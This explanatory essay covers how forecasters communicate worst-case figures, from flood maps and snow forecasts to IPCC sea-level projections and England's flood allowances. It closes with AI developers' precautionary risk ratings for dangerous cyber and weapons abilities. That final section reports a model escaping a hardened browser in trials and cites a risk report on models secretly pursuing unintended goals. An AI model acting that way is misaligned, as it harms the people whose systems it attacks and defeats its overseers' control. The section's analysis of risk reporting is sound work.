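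The hurricane will hit one of the towns, and half the time it brings 12 feet of water, so the chance that at least one town gets more than 8 feet is 50%. The map therefore understates the worst flooding to expect along the coast as a whole. It also overstates how widespread the flooding will be, because no version of this hurricane puts 8 feet of water in more than one town. A relief agency that sent boats and tents for all five would send about five times too many.

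UCAR warns trainees not to read the map as the expected footprint of the flood or use it to infer the highest water along a stretch of coast. The centre's written advisories forecast that peak depth, which should occur somewhere within a broad section of coastline and is 8 to 12 feet in the example. The two products often give different numbers for the same storm because they forecast different quantities.

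One hurricane is also weak evidence of whether the 10% is accurate, even with checks at thousands of points. In half of all storms like the one in the example, no town floods above its mapped depth, and in the other half one town in five does, so the rate comes to 10% only when averaged over many storms.

### Three figures for snow

The surge map shows no central estimate. The National Weather Service does better with snow. Its *Snow Amount Potential* pages, which it still labels experimental, show three maps side by side for a coming storm.

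| Map | Chance of more snow | Other labels the service has used |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end amount | 90% | "Expect at least this much", "Minimum Potential Snow Accumulation" |
| Expected amount | Not given | "Most likely amount" |
| High-end amount | 10% | "Potential for this much", "Maximum Potential Snow Accumulation" |

These are close to the labelled pair of figures the council needed for its storm damage. A ski resort can plan around the expected amount, and a road department can stock enough salt for the high end. The National Weather Service tells users that a wider gap between the low and high figures means a less certain forecast.

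The labels "expected" and "maximum" are misleading. According to *The NWS Probabilistic Snowfall Forecast Experiment*, the official forecast is the mode of the distribution, so if the distribution has a long right tail of heavy snowfalls, the chance of more snow than "expected" is above 50%. "Maximum" is more misleading, because about one snowstorm in ten should exceed it. The phrase "1 in 10 chance of higher snowfall" is clearer than either label.

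Even experts can be drawn to the most extreme forecast. In October 2024, Wasatch Weather Weenies (2024) described finding it impossible not to look first at the snowiest simulation for the ski slopes at Alta, Utah. That simulation showed 28.5 inches, but more than 90% of the simulations produced no snow, so the 10% high-end figure would have been zero. A quantile keeps readers from fixating on one freak simulation, but it can also leave out a rare disaster, as value-at-risk did for the bank with the £200 million loss.

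### What readers do with a worst case

In 2011 Joslyn, Savelli and Nadav-Greenberg published four experiments on what happens when forecasters reduce a probabilistic forecast to its worst case. *Is Anchoring on Estimates of Severity an Adaptive Heuristic?* (Losee, 2014) describes two of the tasks. In one, participants decided whether to issue a wind advisory and estimated the next day's wind speed. One group read only that the wind would reach 15 knots. A second group also read that the wind had a 10% chance of exceeding 27 knots, and a third also read that it had a 10% chance of being below 3 knots.

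People who saw the 27-knot figure estimated higher winds than the other two groups and were more likely to issue the advisory. The 3-knot figure had no comparable effect. In the other task, participants repeatedly decided whether to treat roads against ice, so the low figure was the dangerous one. Those who read that there was a 10% chance of an especially cold night predicted lower temperatures and treated the roads more often. In both tasks, the severity of the extra figure influenced people's estimates, whether the figure was high or low. Psychologists call this kind of influence from a number "anchoring".

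Issuing more advisories was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose wind speed follows a bell curve around 15 knots with a 10% chance of exceeding 27, and an advisory is needed above 20 knots. The chance of needing one is then about 30%, but people who know only the central figure can't work that out. The higher estimates of wind speed are better evidence of bias, because everybody was given the same forecast of 15 knots.

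Those participants saw the central estimate and still shifted their guesses towards the worst case, so printing a central estimate beside a cautious figure does not fully remove the bias. The bias is probably at least as large in readers who see only the cautious figure, because they have no central estimate to pull their guesses back down. This fits Hine's finding that people took 65,000 swine flu deaths for a prediction. Losee describes the direction of these shifts but not their size, so it is hard to say how much the bias would matter in practice.

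Later experiments differ on how strongly earlier forecasts influence people. *Weather Warning Uncertainty* reports two in which people saw a series of hurricane warnings. Those who had seen a warning for category 5, the most severe, tended to overestimate the threat even after the storm was downgraded, although the effect varied with the type of judgement. In Losee's own two experiments, people saw a sequence of sunny, cloudy or stormy reports, then answered questions about Friday's weather and whether they would hold a pool party. They mostly followed the latest report, even when Wednesday's weather was no help in predicting Friday's. The results may differ because an ordinary storm is less memorable than a category 5 hurricane.

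A review by Kause (2021) found that people understood climate information better when ranges gave both a lower and an upper number, and when the text explained why the figures were uncertain. People with better numerical skills also understood more, so a format that works for numerate readers may fail for others.

The wording around a number also affects how people read it. A European food safety document, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, cites experiments by Hohle and Teigen, who found that "more than x% chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "less than x% chance" draws attention to it not happening. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* argues that negative terms such as "unlikely" can make readers think that scientists disagree, and recommends positive terms for the same probability. Calling a worst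 case "unlikely" so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast might therefore weaken their confidence in the science behind it.

### Whether ranges cost trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants.

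In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the estimate with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the estimate alone and the range could have been due to chance.

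When they pooled the four online experiments, they measured each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Effect compared with a single estimate | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A small fall in trust in the number is appropriate, because the number is less certain than it looked without a range. Officials worry more that people will lose trust in those who produced the number, but ranges caused almost no loss of that trust. In a migration experiment with a national sample, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the range in the same way as everyone else.

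Readers accept a wide range more readily when it comes with a central estimate. In one experiment, about 1,200 people read a news story on the fall in unemployment in one of eight formats. Trust in the number did not drop significantly when the story gave the fall as 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. When the story gave only the range, trust dropped by about a third of a standard deviation.

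The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw a real story reporting an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly more uncertain, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range barely changed people's sense of how uncertain the number was. They suspected that readers without context can't tell whether a range is wide or narrow. If so, many users of the snow maps may notice the range without learning how confident the forecasters are.

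All of these figures concerned the present or the recent past, and their ranges were roughly symmetrical, whereas a worst case for next year concerns the future and is one-sided. Older research on risk estimates is also less reassuring. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* reviews work by Johnson and Slovic, who found that people perceived more risk when given ranges than when given single estimates, and that they took the upper limit to be the most reliable number. In a related study, many participants blamed the uncertainty on the experts' self-interest or incompetence. Readers seem to treat a range for a threat differently from a range for a statistic, and to lean towards the worst end as Joslyn's participants did.

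### False alarms

A figure with a 10% chance of being exceeded will look too high about nine times out of ten. Forecasters fear that people will then ignore the next one. In March 2013, they predicted 5 to 10 inches of snow for Washington and Baltimore, and 0.2 inches fell (Freedman 2013, *D.C. Snow No-Show A Lesson in Forecasting Uncertainty*). In December 2025, the National Weather Service warned of dangerous winds in western Washington state, where gusts reached only about 30 miles an hour. The meteorologist Mass (2025) received dozens of emails complaining about the forecast.

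Mass blamed poor communication of uncertainty and argued that forecasters should issue a warning only when they are "absolutely sure". He has a point about this particular product, because its official definition requires dangerous winds to be imminent or already occurring. But certainty is far too strict as a general rule. Suppose the seaside council can spend £5,000 on flood barriers that would prevent £100,000 of damage in a flood. The barriers are worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. Over ten storms that each have a 10% chance of flooding the town, the council spends £50,000 and avoids £100,000 of damage on average. The council is right to act on all ten warnings, even though about nine of them are false alarms.

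People may not see it that way after the ninth. LeClerc cites research showing that people judge a rare event less likely after living through many occasions when it didn't happen than after only reading its probability. He also describes people ignoring accurate warnings. About 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". In some of New York's most exposed areas, about two thirds did the same before Superstorm Sandy in 2012. The bias towards severe figures found in laboratory studies evidently doesn't guarantee that people will evacuate.

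Numerical probabilities seem to be a better remedy than stronger words. In LeClerc's experiments, non-experts consistently made better hypothetical weather and climate decisions when forecasts included estimates of uncertainty, though some formats worked better than others. In 2015 LeClerc and Joslyn reported that numerical probabilities appeared to counteract the harmful effects of false alarms. This makes sense, since people may well think the forecaster was wrong if a calm day follows a "warning", but have no reason to if the forecast was a "30% chance". A 2018 study by Grounds and Joslyn found that people with no more than a high school education benefited as much from such forecasts as college graduates.

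The National Hurricane Center leaves such numbers out of some of its products. Its storm surge warnings mark the places where flooding could threaten lives, which UCAR considers easier for the media to use and harder for the public to misread. In issuing such a warning, forecasters make a decision on the reader's behalf. That helps someone who needs to know whether to leave, but it is of little use to the council officer, who has to compare the risk with the cost of her barriers.

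### Officials and unfamiliar risks

Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public, many of them on imaginary decisions. The World Meteorological Organization's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* says emergency managers need to know the worst-case and alternative scenarios, while many other users want only a single forecast. Not all officials want more detail, though. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers complained to a meeting of atmospheric scientists about getting 61 models of a storm track, saying, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

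Training may not stop the severity of an event from affecting how likely people judge it to be. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found this effect in professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, who seemed unaware of it, though the evidence that they were unaware was preliminary. If specialists mix severity and likelihood when they write a warning, a minister who reads it can't be expected to separate them. But judging likelihood is a different task from choosing a policy, and an official who makes the same decision every winter gets feedback that participants in a short experiment do not.

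Weather is also an unusually familiar danger. Most people know what a gale feels like and have seen many forecasts succeed or fail, so they can compare a printed figure of 27 knots with their own experience. Sea-level rise is less familiar. Stanford News (2019) describes an experiment in which 1,174 American adults read a prediction of the most likely rise over the next century, either alone, with a worst case, or with both a worst and a best case. Howe, one of the researchers, suggested that the public may trust predictions more when scientists acknowledge the uncertainty than when they play it down. But people can trust a prediction without understanding it. If a danger has never occurred, readers have no experience to check the worst case against, and might either rely on it too heavily or dismiss it as fantasy.

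## Sea-level rise: high-end figures without an agreed probability

American forecasters can put a 10% chance on their worst-case flood map because they have years of records showing how far off each storm forecast was. No such records exist for the collapse of an ice sheet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, publishes a range for future sea-level rise with a probability, and next to it a much higher figure without one.

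### A range and a figure outside it

The IPCC's 2021 report projects sea level under five scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. In the highest scenario, the median rise by 2100 is 0.77 m above the 1995–2014 average, and the "likely" range is 0.63 to 1.01 m. The report adds that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" in the same scenario "cannot be ruled out", a phrase that some AI developers now use about their models.

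The IPCC uses two scales for these statements. Likelihood is a probability, and "likely" means at least 66%. Confidence describes the amount of evidence and how well experts agree about it.

| Statement for the highest emissions | Rise by 2100 | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.77 m | Central estimate | Medium |
| Likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | At least 66% | Medium |
| High-end figure | Approaching 2 m | None given | Low |

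The IPCC's main sea-level chart shows the high-end case as a dashed line well above the shaded ranges. The line follows the 83rd percentile of projections that include ice-sheet collapse, so some of those projections are higher still. The IPCC gives only likely ranges for sea level, with no official 95th percentile for councils to use, because it finds the rest of the distribution too hard to estimate.

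Every figure in the table depends on very high emissions. In the middle scenario the likely range is 0.44 to 0.76 m. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) write in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* that current policies lead to emissions well below the highest scenario. But the IPCC produced low-confidence projections only for that scenario and a low one, where ice-sheet collapse adds relatively little. It had too little research to produce them for the path in between, which the world is closer to.

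### Why the ice sheets are so hard to predict

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Floating shelves of ice around its edge hold it back. Scientists worry about two ways in which it could retreat quickly, and they call the first marine ice sheet instability:

1. Warm water or air thins or breaks up a shelf.
2. The glacier behind it speeds up, and the line where the ice lifts off the ground and starts to float moves inland.
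3. In places the ground slopes down towards the interior, so the ice at the new line is thicker.
4. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, and the line moves inland again.

The second, marine ice cliff instability, could be faster. If an ice shelf disappears quickly, it leaves a cliff at the front of the glacier. A tall enough cliff can't support its own weight, so it collapses and exposes another cliff behind it, which may be taller.

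Experts disagree about whether ice cliffs would fail in this runaway way. Only one of the Antarctic models the IPCC used for its 2021 report includes the process. Simulations of Thwaites Glacier published in 2024 produced no runaway cliff collapse this century, though the researchers still expected the glacier to retreat unstably in later centuries.

In the highest-emissions scenario, the model with collapsing ice cliffs projects a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 m by 2300, while the other methods project 1.7 to 6.3 m. The average of the two midpoints is about 8.4 m, which is outside both ranges.

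More computing won't soon produce an agreed probability for the high-end figures. Kopp and colleagues quote the IPCC's list of problems, which includes poor understanding of the processes, few data to test the models against, and results that are very sensitive to uncertain inputs. Models differ even on whether Antarctica as a whole will raise or lower sea level this century. The IPCC has low confidence in every projection beyond 2150.

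### Deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they can't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg called the unmeasurable kind "ambiguity" and showed that people treat it differently from ordinary risk. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and would also rather bet on black from the first. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, because the first choice implies that they think it is below 50% and the second implies that they think it is above 50%.

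Deep uncertainty is a closely related idea. In a 2003 definition by Robert Lempert and colleagues, which Kopp and colleagues quote, it exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- which models describe how the system works
- which probability distributions to use for the important quantities
- how to value the possible outcomes

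Sea level meets the first two conditions because of the ice sheets. Emissions are another source of ambiguity, which scientists usually handle by making a separate projection for each emissions scenario.

Despite deep uncertainty about sea-level rise, the IPCC kept what experts did agree on by using a "probability box", which records the lowest and highest value that any method gives for each percentile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method puts the 17th percentile at 0.6 m and the 83rd at 0.9 m, while another puts them at 0.7 m and 1.6 m. The 17th percentile then ranges only from 0.6 to 0.7 m, but the 83rd ranges from 0.9 to 1.6 m. Under both methods, the rise has at least a 66% chance of falling between 0.6 and 1.6 m.

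The IPCC based its likely range of sea-level rise on a probability box built from two large sets of ice-sheet simulations. It then built a wider box by adding a model in which ice cliffs collapse and a structured survey of expert judgement. It had medium confidence in the narrow box and low confidence in the wide one, to which it assigned no likelihood.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a single probability distribution, so it is hard to use under deep uncertainty. One alternative is an "adaptation pathway", in which planners start with measures they are unlikely to regret and decide in advance what to do if the water reaches certain levels. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects 1.4 million people in and around London, sets out several pathways for different amounts of sea-level rise, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing flood risk in the face of a changing climate*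 (2021).

The IPCC's 2021 report also helps planners by estimating when the sea will rise past each half-metre or so, up to 2 m. The sea will probably reach the lower levels eventually, so the main doubt is when. A council that knows its wall will fail at 0.5 m of rise can ask how soon it has to act, which is often easier to answer than how high the sea will be in 2100.

### The Environment Agency's percentile rules

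The Environment Agency advises planners on flood risk in England. Someone has to decide how high to build a floor, so the agency can't leave developers to choose from a probability box. Its *Flood risk assessments* guidance sets "allowances", amounts that developers add to present-day river flows, rainfall or sea levels.

| Allowance | Percentile of projections | Projections above it | Available for the sea? |
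|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 50th | 50% | No |
| Higher central | 70th | 30% | Yes |
| Upper end | 95th | 5% | Yes |
| H++ | None | Not stated | Yes, 1.9 m by 2100 |

The guidance also matches allowances to uses:

| Hazard | Development | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| River flooding | Houses, shops and most other buildings | Central |
| River flooding | Essential infrastructure | Higher central |
| Heavy rain | Anything that will last beyond 2100 | Upper end |
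| Heavy rain | Anything with a shorter life | Central |
| Sea-level rise | All development | Both higher central and upper end |
| Sea-level rise | Major projects that need an extreme test | H++ as well |

For major projects, such as new settlements, large urban extensions and nationally significant infrastructure like power stations, H++ is combined with other pessimistic assumptions about storm surges, wind, waves and river flow. The Environment Agency calls this a "sensitivity test", and developers use it to check that they could adapt the project later.

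The rules also forbid houses on land with the highest risk of river flooding. A developer whose scheme might push river water onto neighbours normally calculates the effect with the central allowance, but must use the higher central one if the neighbours include essential infrastructure. The level of caution depends on who would suffer from a mistake, much as aircraft rules set a stricter strength requirement for parts that have no backup.

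The Environment Agency's *Flood and coastal risk projects, schemes and strategies* tells engineers to design public coastal defences for the 70th percentile of projected sea-level rise, test them against the 95th, and then check how they perform under the extreme H++ scenario. H++ usually stays out of the design and the economic appraisal. Each of these cautious figures has a separate use, like the concrete strengths in the Eurocodes, but none of them is a central estimate.

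The guidance gives developers no median for sea-level rise, and its percentiles come from the very high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, so it is cautious in two ways. A level that 5% of projections exceed therefore doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of being exceeded. The true chance is smaller if the world emits less than RCP8.5 assumes, and larger if the ice sheets behave in ways that the projections miss. Nobody can say which effect will be stronger. The Welsh Government's *Adapting to climate change* (2026) is more open about its own allowances, which assume warming of about 4.3°C by 2100. It says that this may be "considered precautionary", and justifies it as a way to take account of uncertainty in the models.

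### One site, three water levels

Suppose the seaside council from the storm example is in south-east England and wants to build 60 homes near the shore. Today the sea there has a 1-in-200 chance each year of reaching 4.50 m (an invented figure) above the national reference level.

1. The guidance gives homes a life of at least 100 years, so the council's engineer calculates the rise to 2125, the last year in the official table.
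2. The higher central allowance for the south-east is 5.7 mm a year up to 2035. The data on present-day extremes start from 2017, so the engineer counts 18 years, or 103 mm.
3. The allowances for the next three 30-year periods are 261, 348 and 393 mm. The total is 1,105 mm, or about 1.10 m.
4. The same sum with the upper end allowance gives 124 + 339 + 474 + 546 = 1,483 mm, or 1.48 m.

If the council were planning a whole new town, the engineer would also test the plan against the H++ scenario. The scenario is a sea-level rise of 1.9 m by 2100, plus 2 mm a year from 2017 for higher storm surges, which adds 0.17 m by 2100.

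| Allowance | Extreme water level in 2100 | Extreme water level in 2125 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher central | 5.28 m | 5.60 m |
| Upper end | 5.53 m | 5.98 m |
| H++ | 6.57 m | No figure |

The H++ level is slightly too high, because the 1.9 m counts from 1990 and some of that rise had already happened by 2017.

The council must assess the 60 homes against both 5.60 m and 5.98 m, but the guidance doesn't require it to build for the higher figure. It must consider how deep and fast the flood would be, how vulnerable the residents are, and whether there is room to improve the defences later. It could reasonably raise the floors above 5.60 m and keep a strip of land free for a future wall. If the site included a care home or had no space for a wall, 5.98 m would be the safer choice.

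### Should the extreme figure have a probability?

The IPCC called a major Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise in the 21st century "unlikely" in 1990, rated its likelihood "low" in 1995, and called it "very unlikely" in 2001. Satellites and field surveys then found changes in the ice that the models couldn't explain. In its 2007 report the IPCC said it could not assess the likelihood, and it gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for total sea-level rise.

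Some researchers thought this refusal was courageous. Others complained that it would confuse people, because the tables still showed a range of model results that left out rapid changes in the ice. The report estimated that faster ice flow might add up to 0.17 m, but didn't include that in the totals. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have based their plans on the incomplete range alone.

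The defenders' best evidence is the IPCC's record. The phrase "very unlikely" seemed well founded in 2001, but the IPCC withdrew it six years later, even though scientists had learned more about the ice by then. A precise percentage given today might not last any longer. People could also easily copy it into a spreadsheet without noting the low confidence behind it.

Critics answer that when a report gives no probability, readers supply their own. Readers can go badly wrong even when a report does give one, as happened with the IPCC's 2013 report. It gave a likely range, meaning a probability of about 66%. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the report's numbers and were prepared without help from an IPCC author. Four took the range to have a 90% probability and one took it to mean 66% or more, so none read it as intended. The report also warned that an ice-sheet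 collapse could add several tenths of a metre. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for this, but only one gave the warning as its reason.

Wording can also imply a probability. The IPCC calls its dashed line a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, but its definition covers outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*. The IPCC could easily have chosen a different label. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* repeats the full definition, whereas a British minister's written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Flood Control*, calls H++ scenarios "low likelihood". That presents an unknown probability as a low one, which is the sort of claim that the IPCC had stopped making.

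The opposite mistake is to treat the extreme figure as the forecast. In earlier studies, people tended to see the top of a range as its most reliable number. *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections* (Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues, 2023) warns that putting an extreme value into a plan can make the public and politicians expect costlier and more disruptive measures than they may need.

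American states have tried several ways to avoid both errors:

- Maryland put the better-supported projections in its main table and described the higher ones in the text below. In an early draft both were in tables, and the authors worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence.
- California printed percentiles with an H++ column beside them, then told planners to use the 83rd percentile where they could tolerate some risk and H++ where they could tolerate almost none.
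- New Jersey combined several distributions and gave bounds, such as a "less than 17%" chance of exceeding a given height.

New Jersey's approach seems the best of these, since it gives planners some information about probability without false precision. Bounds are often enough for a decision. Suppose the council is building a sea wall and could spend an extra £200,000 on foundations that would carry a taller wall later. Without them, a rise close to 2 m would cost it another £10 million in rebuilding. Leaving interest aside, the stronger foundations are worth buying if the chance of such a rise is above 2%. If experts' estimates run from 3% to 15%, the foundations are worth buying on any of these estimates. If they cost £1 million instead, the threshold is 10%, and the answer depends on which expert the council believes.

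In its 2021 report the IPCC moved the high-end projections out of the caveats and into its main tables and charts, so that planners would not overlook them again. At least some readers noticed, since RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, listed the new high-end scenario among its top three impressions of the report. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked on IPCC reports, accept that nobody has yet established whether the new format leads to better plans.

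### What planners did with the figures

Hirschfeld and colleagues surveyed 253 coastal planners in 49 countries, too early for the 2021 report to have affected their answers much. About 72% worked in places that had formally adopted sea-level projections. Of the 143 who used one of four standard formats, most used a single number.

| Format | Share of planners | Median figures for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
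| One estimate | 53% | 0.90 m |
| Low and high | 14% | 0.61 and 1.40 m |
| Low, intermediate and high | 20% | 0.42, 0.71 and 1.21 m |
| The same three plus a high-end figure | 13% | 0.53, 1.19, 1.91 and 3.05 m |

The single estimates ranged from zero, in eight places, to 2.03 m in Hayward, California. Some are central estimates and others are clearly cautious, so a reader who sees only "we plan for 0.9 m" can't tell which kind 0.9 m is.

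Planners who had a high-end figure also had a higher "high" figure than those who didn't, 1.91 m against 1.21 m. The extreme number may have raised their other figures, as the 27-knot figure did in the wind experiment. But these planners were mostly American and may have had local reasons to expect more sea-level rise, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Official guidance seems to strongly influence whether planners use a high-end figure. In the United States, 29% of the planners surveyed used one, and California's guidance recommends a figure of about 3 m for the most risk-averse decisions. No Canadian planner used a high-end figure, and 84% of them had a single estimate. Most of the Canadians worked in British Columbia, where the guidance recommends 1 m by 2100. The sample isn't representative, since half of the respondents were in North America and planners passed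 the questionnaire on to people they knew. Planners who ignore sea-level rise probably didn't reply.

### High-end figures since 2021

Several of the extreme figures for 2100 have come down. The US government's highest scenario was 2.5 m in 2017, and California and New York City based their own high-end scenarios on it. In 2022 a federal task force cut the US figure to 2.0 m because of the IPCC's report. That year, scientists working with coastal planners put the high end at up to 1.6 m for very high emissions and 0.9 m for modest warming.

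British researchers published new "storylines" for the UK in 2026. They call the most severe, which includes the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet, a "reasonable worst case", according to AlphaGalileo's *Urgent cuts to global greenhouse gas emissions needed*. It does not seem to have a likelihood score, unlike the scenarios in the National Risk Register. *Sea Level Rise and Planning*, a summary by the flood-risk consultancy Unda, puts the rise in this storyline at 1.2 to 1.5 m by 2100, well below the 1.9 m of H++, but at 16.5 to 17.5 m by 2300. On current emissions pledges, the rise would be about 0.6 m by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 m by 2300.

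England's H++ figure is older than all of these. It dates from climate projections published in 2009, and the Met Office kept it when it updated the rest in 2018. Weeks, Allison and colleagues, in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK*, say it no longer reflects what scientists know about unstable ice sheets. In their proposed new version, planners first screen a decision against an updated extreme storyline, then compare the costs of options across a wider set of projections. Some of them work for the Environment Agency, which still publishes the old figure.

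A lower number for 2100 may not make planning easier. The H++ scenario ends in that year, but a house built now should last until at least 2126, and most of the rise in the severe storyline comes after 2100. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that raising existing defences to the levels in the high-end scenarios would be "extremely challenging", and urged continued monitoring so that scientists can spot any departure from the expected rise. An adaptation pathway depends on that monitoring, because a council can wait to build a taller wall only if the warning leaves enough time to build it.

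## Cautious figures in AI risk reports today

The IPCC gives a median and a likely range beside the sea-level rise that it "cannot rule out". AI developers who write that they "cannot rule out" a risk from a model usually give neither.

### Treating a model as dangerous to be safe

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. The top two levels, High and Critical, each require stricter safeguards. In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as if it had reached a danger threshold because the developer can't rule out that it has. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, also as a precaution.

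OpenAI went further with Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
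- It can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It changed its wording about Astra twice in 25 days, first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and then in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Wording on the Critical level | What OpenAI was doing |
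|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" it | Strengthening monitoring and containment during training |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" it | Preparing a release with limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

The September verdict drew on benchmarks and expert trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from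 an ordinary account.

This is strong evidence, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement gives no number for "many". The company had to use judgement to reach its verdict from the test results.

### The missing probability

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out Critical abilities, so readers could not tell what the company thought most likely. A developer could honestly write "cannot rule out" whether it put the chance of such abilities at 10% or 90%. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) fairly paraphrased this as "may possess", which is just as vague. The IPCC's phrase is easier to interpret because readers can see how far the extreme figure is from the median.

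The difference matters to people outside the company. Suppose a hospital can bring forward a security upgrade for £100,000, and doing so would save it £500,000 if a model with Critical abilities is about to become available to attackers. Upgrading early is worth the cost if the chance of that is above 20%. The hospital could not tell from OpenAI's statement whether the chance was above 20%.

OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not giving a percentage. It published the warning the day after reaching its conclusion, which was based on evaluations run over the previous few days, so any percentage would have been rough. A fast warning was probably more useful than a slow estimate. But OpenAI didn't give even a rough central judgement, such as "more likely than not".

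Without a stated probability, nobody can backtest these designations either. If a developer designated models whenever it saw at least a 30% chance that they were over the threshold, outsiders could check over the years whether at least 30% of the designated models were. The Astra case was resolved within a month, and the model was over the threshold, but one confirmed case is compatible with almost any level of caution.

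OpenAI's August statement has two of the five items on a complete label. It defines the quantity (the two conditions) and makes the use clear (deciding on safeguards). It gives no probability. It also gives no period, although better tools could make the same model more dangerous a year later. The September announcement adds an important condition, because the published test results came from a version with special access for security work, not the default product.

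Critical is also the highest rating, so it has no upper limit. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026) reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws. An automated system built around it flagged 2,308 possible problems in the core of the Linux operating system, reproduced 1,724 of them and produced 948 working attacks. These counts are much better evidence of "many" than the September trials, but a reader who sees only the ratings can't tell the two models apart.

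Caution of this kind costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that designates every model as a precaution incurs that overhead for the harmless ones too, so designation is not automatically the safe choice. JCGM made the same point about padded measurement uncertainties.

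### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic made its first precautionary designation in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it acted because it could no longer clearly rule that out.

Anthropic's later language is firmer. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* adds that the company expects some safeguards might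 "fail to operate as intended".

A share prospectus is a poor source for a central estimate. Companies list risks in it partly so that investors can't later say they weren't warned, so they have little reason to leave any out. The prospectus also describes a different capability from the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. "Meaningful assistance" with weapons is a lower bar than the report's updated threshold, which concerns help with developing "novel" biological and chemical weapons. A reader who combined the two documents could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had announced crossing that threshold.

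The *Risk Report* does contain central judgements, in words. On the danger that a model secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, Anthropic's claims include these:

- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely".
- If it did exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

A sceptical reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that something contains it. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 5% × 40% = 2%. A trusting reader who takes the phrases to mean 1% and 75% gets 1% × 25% = 0.25%, one-eighth as high. A scale that fixes the meaning of each phrase, like the IPCC's, narrows this gap only for readers who know and use it.

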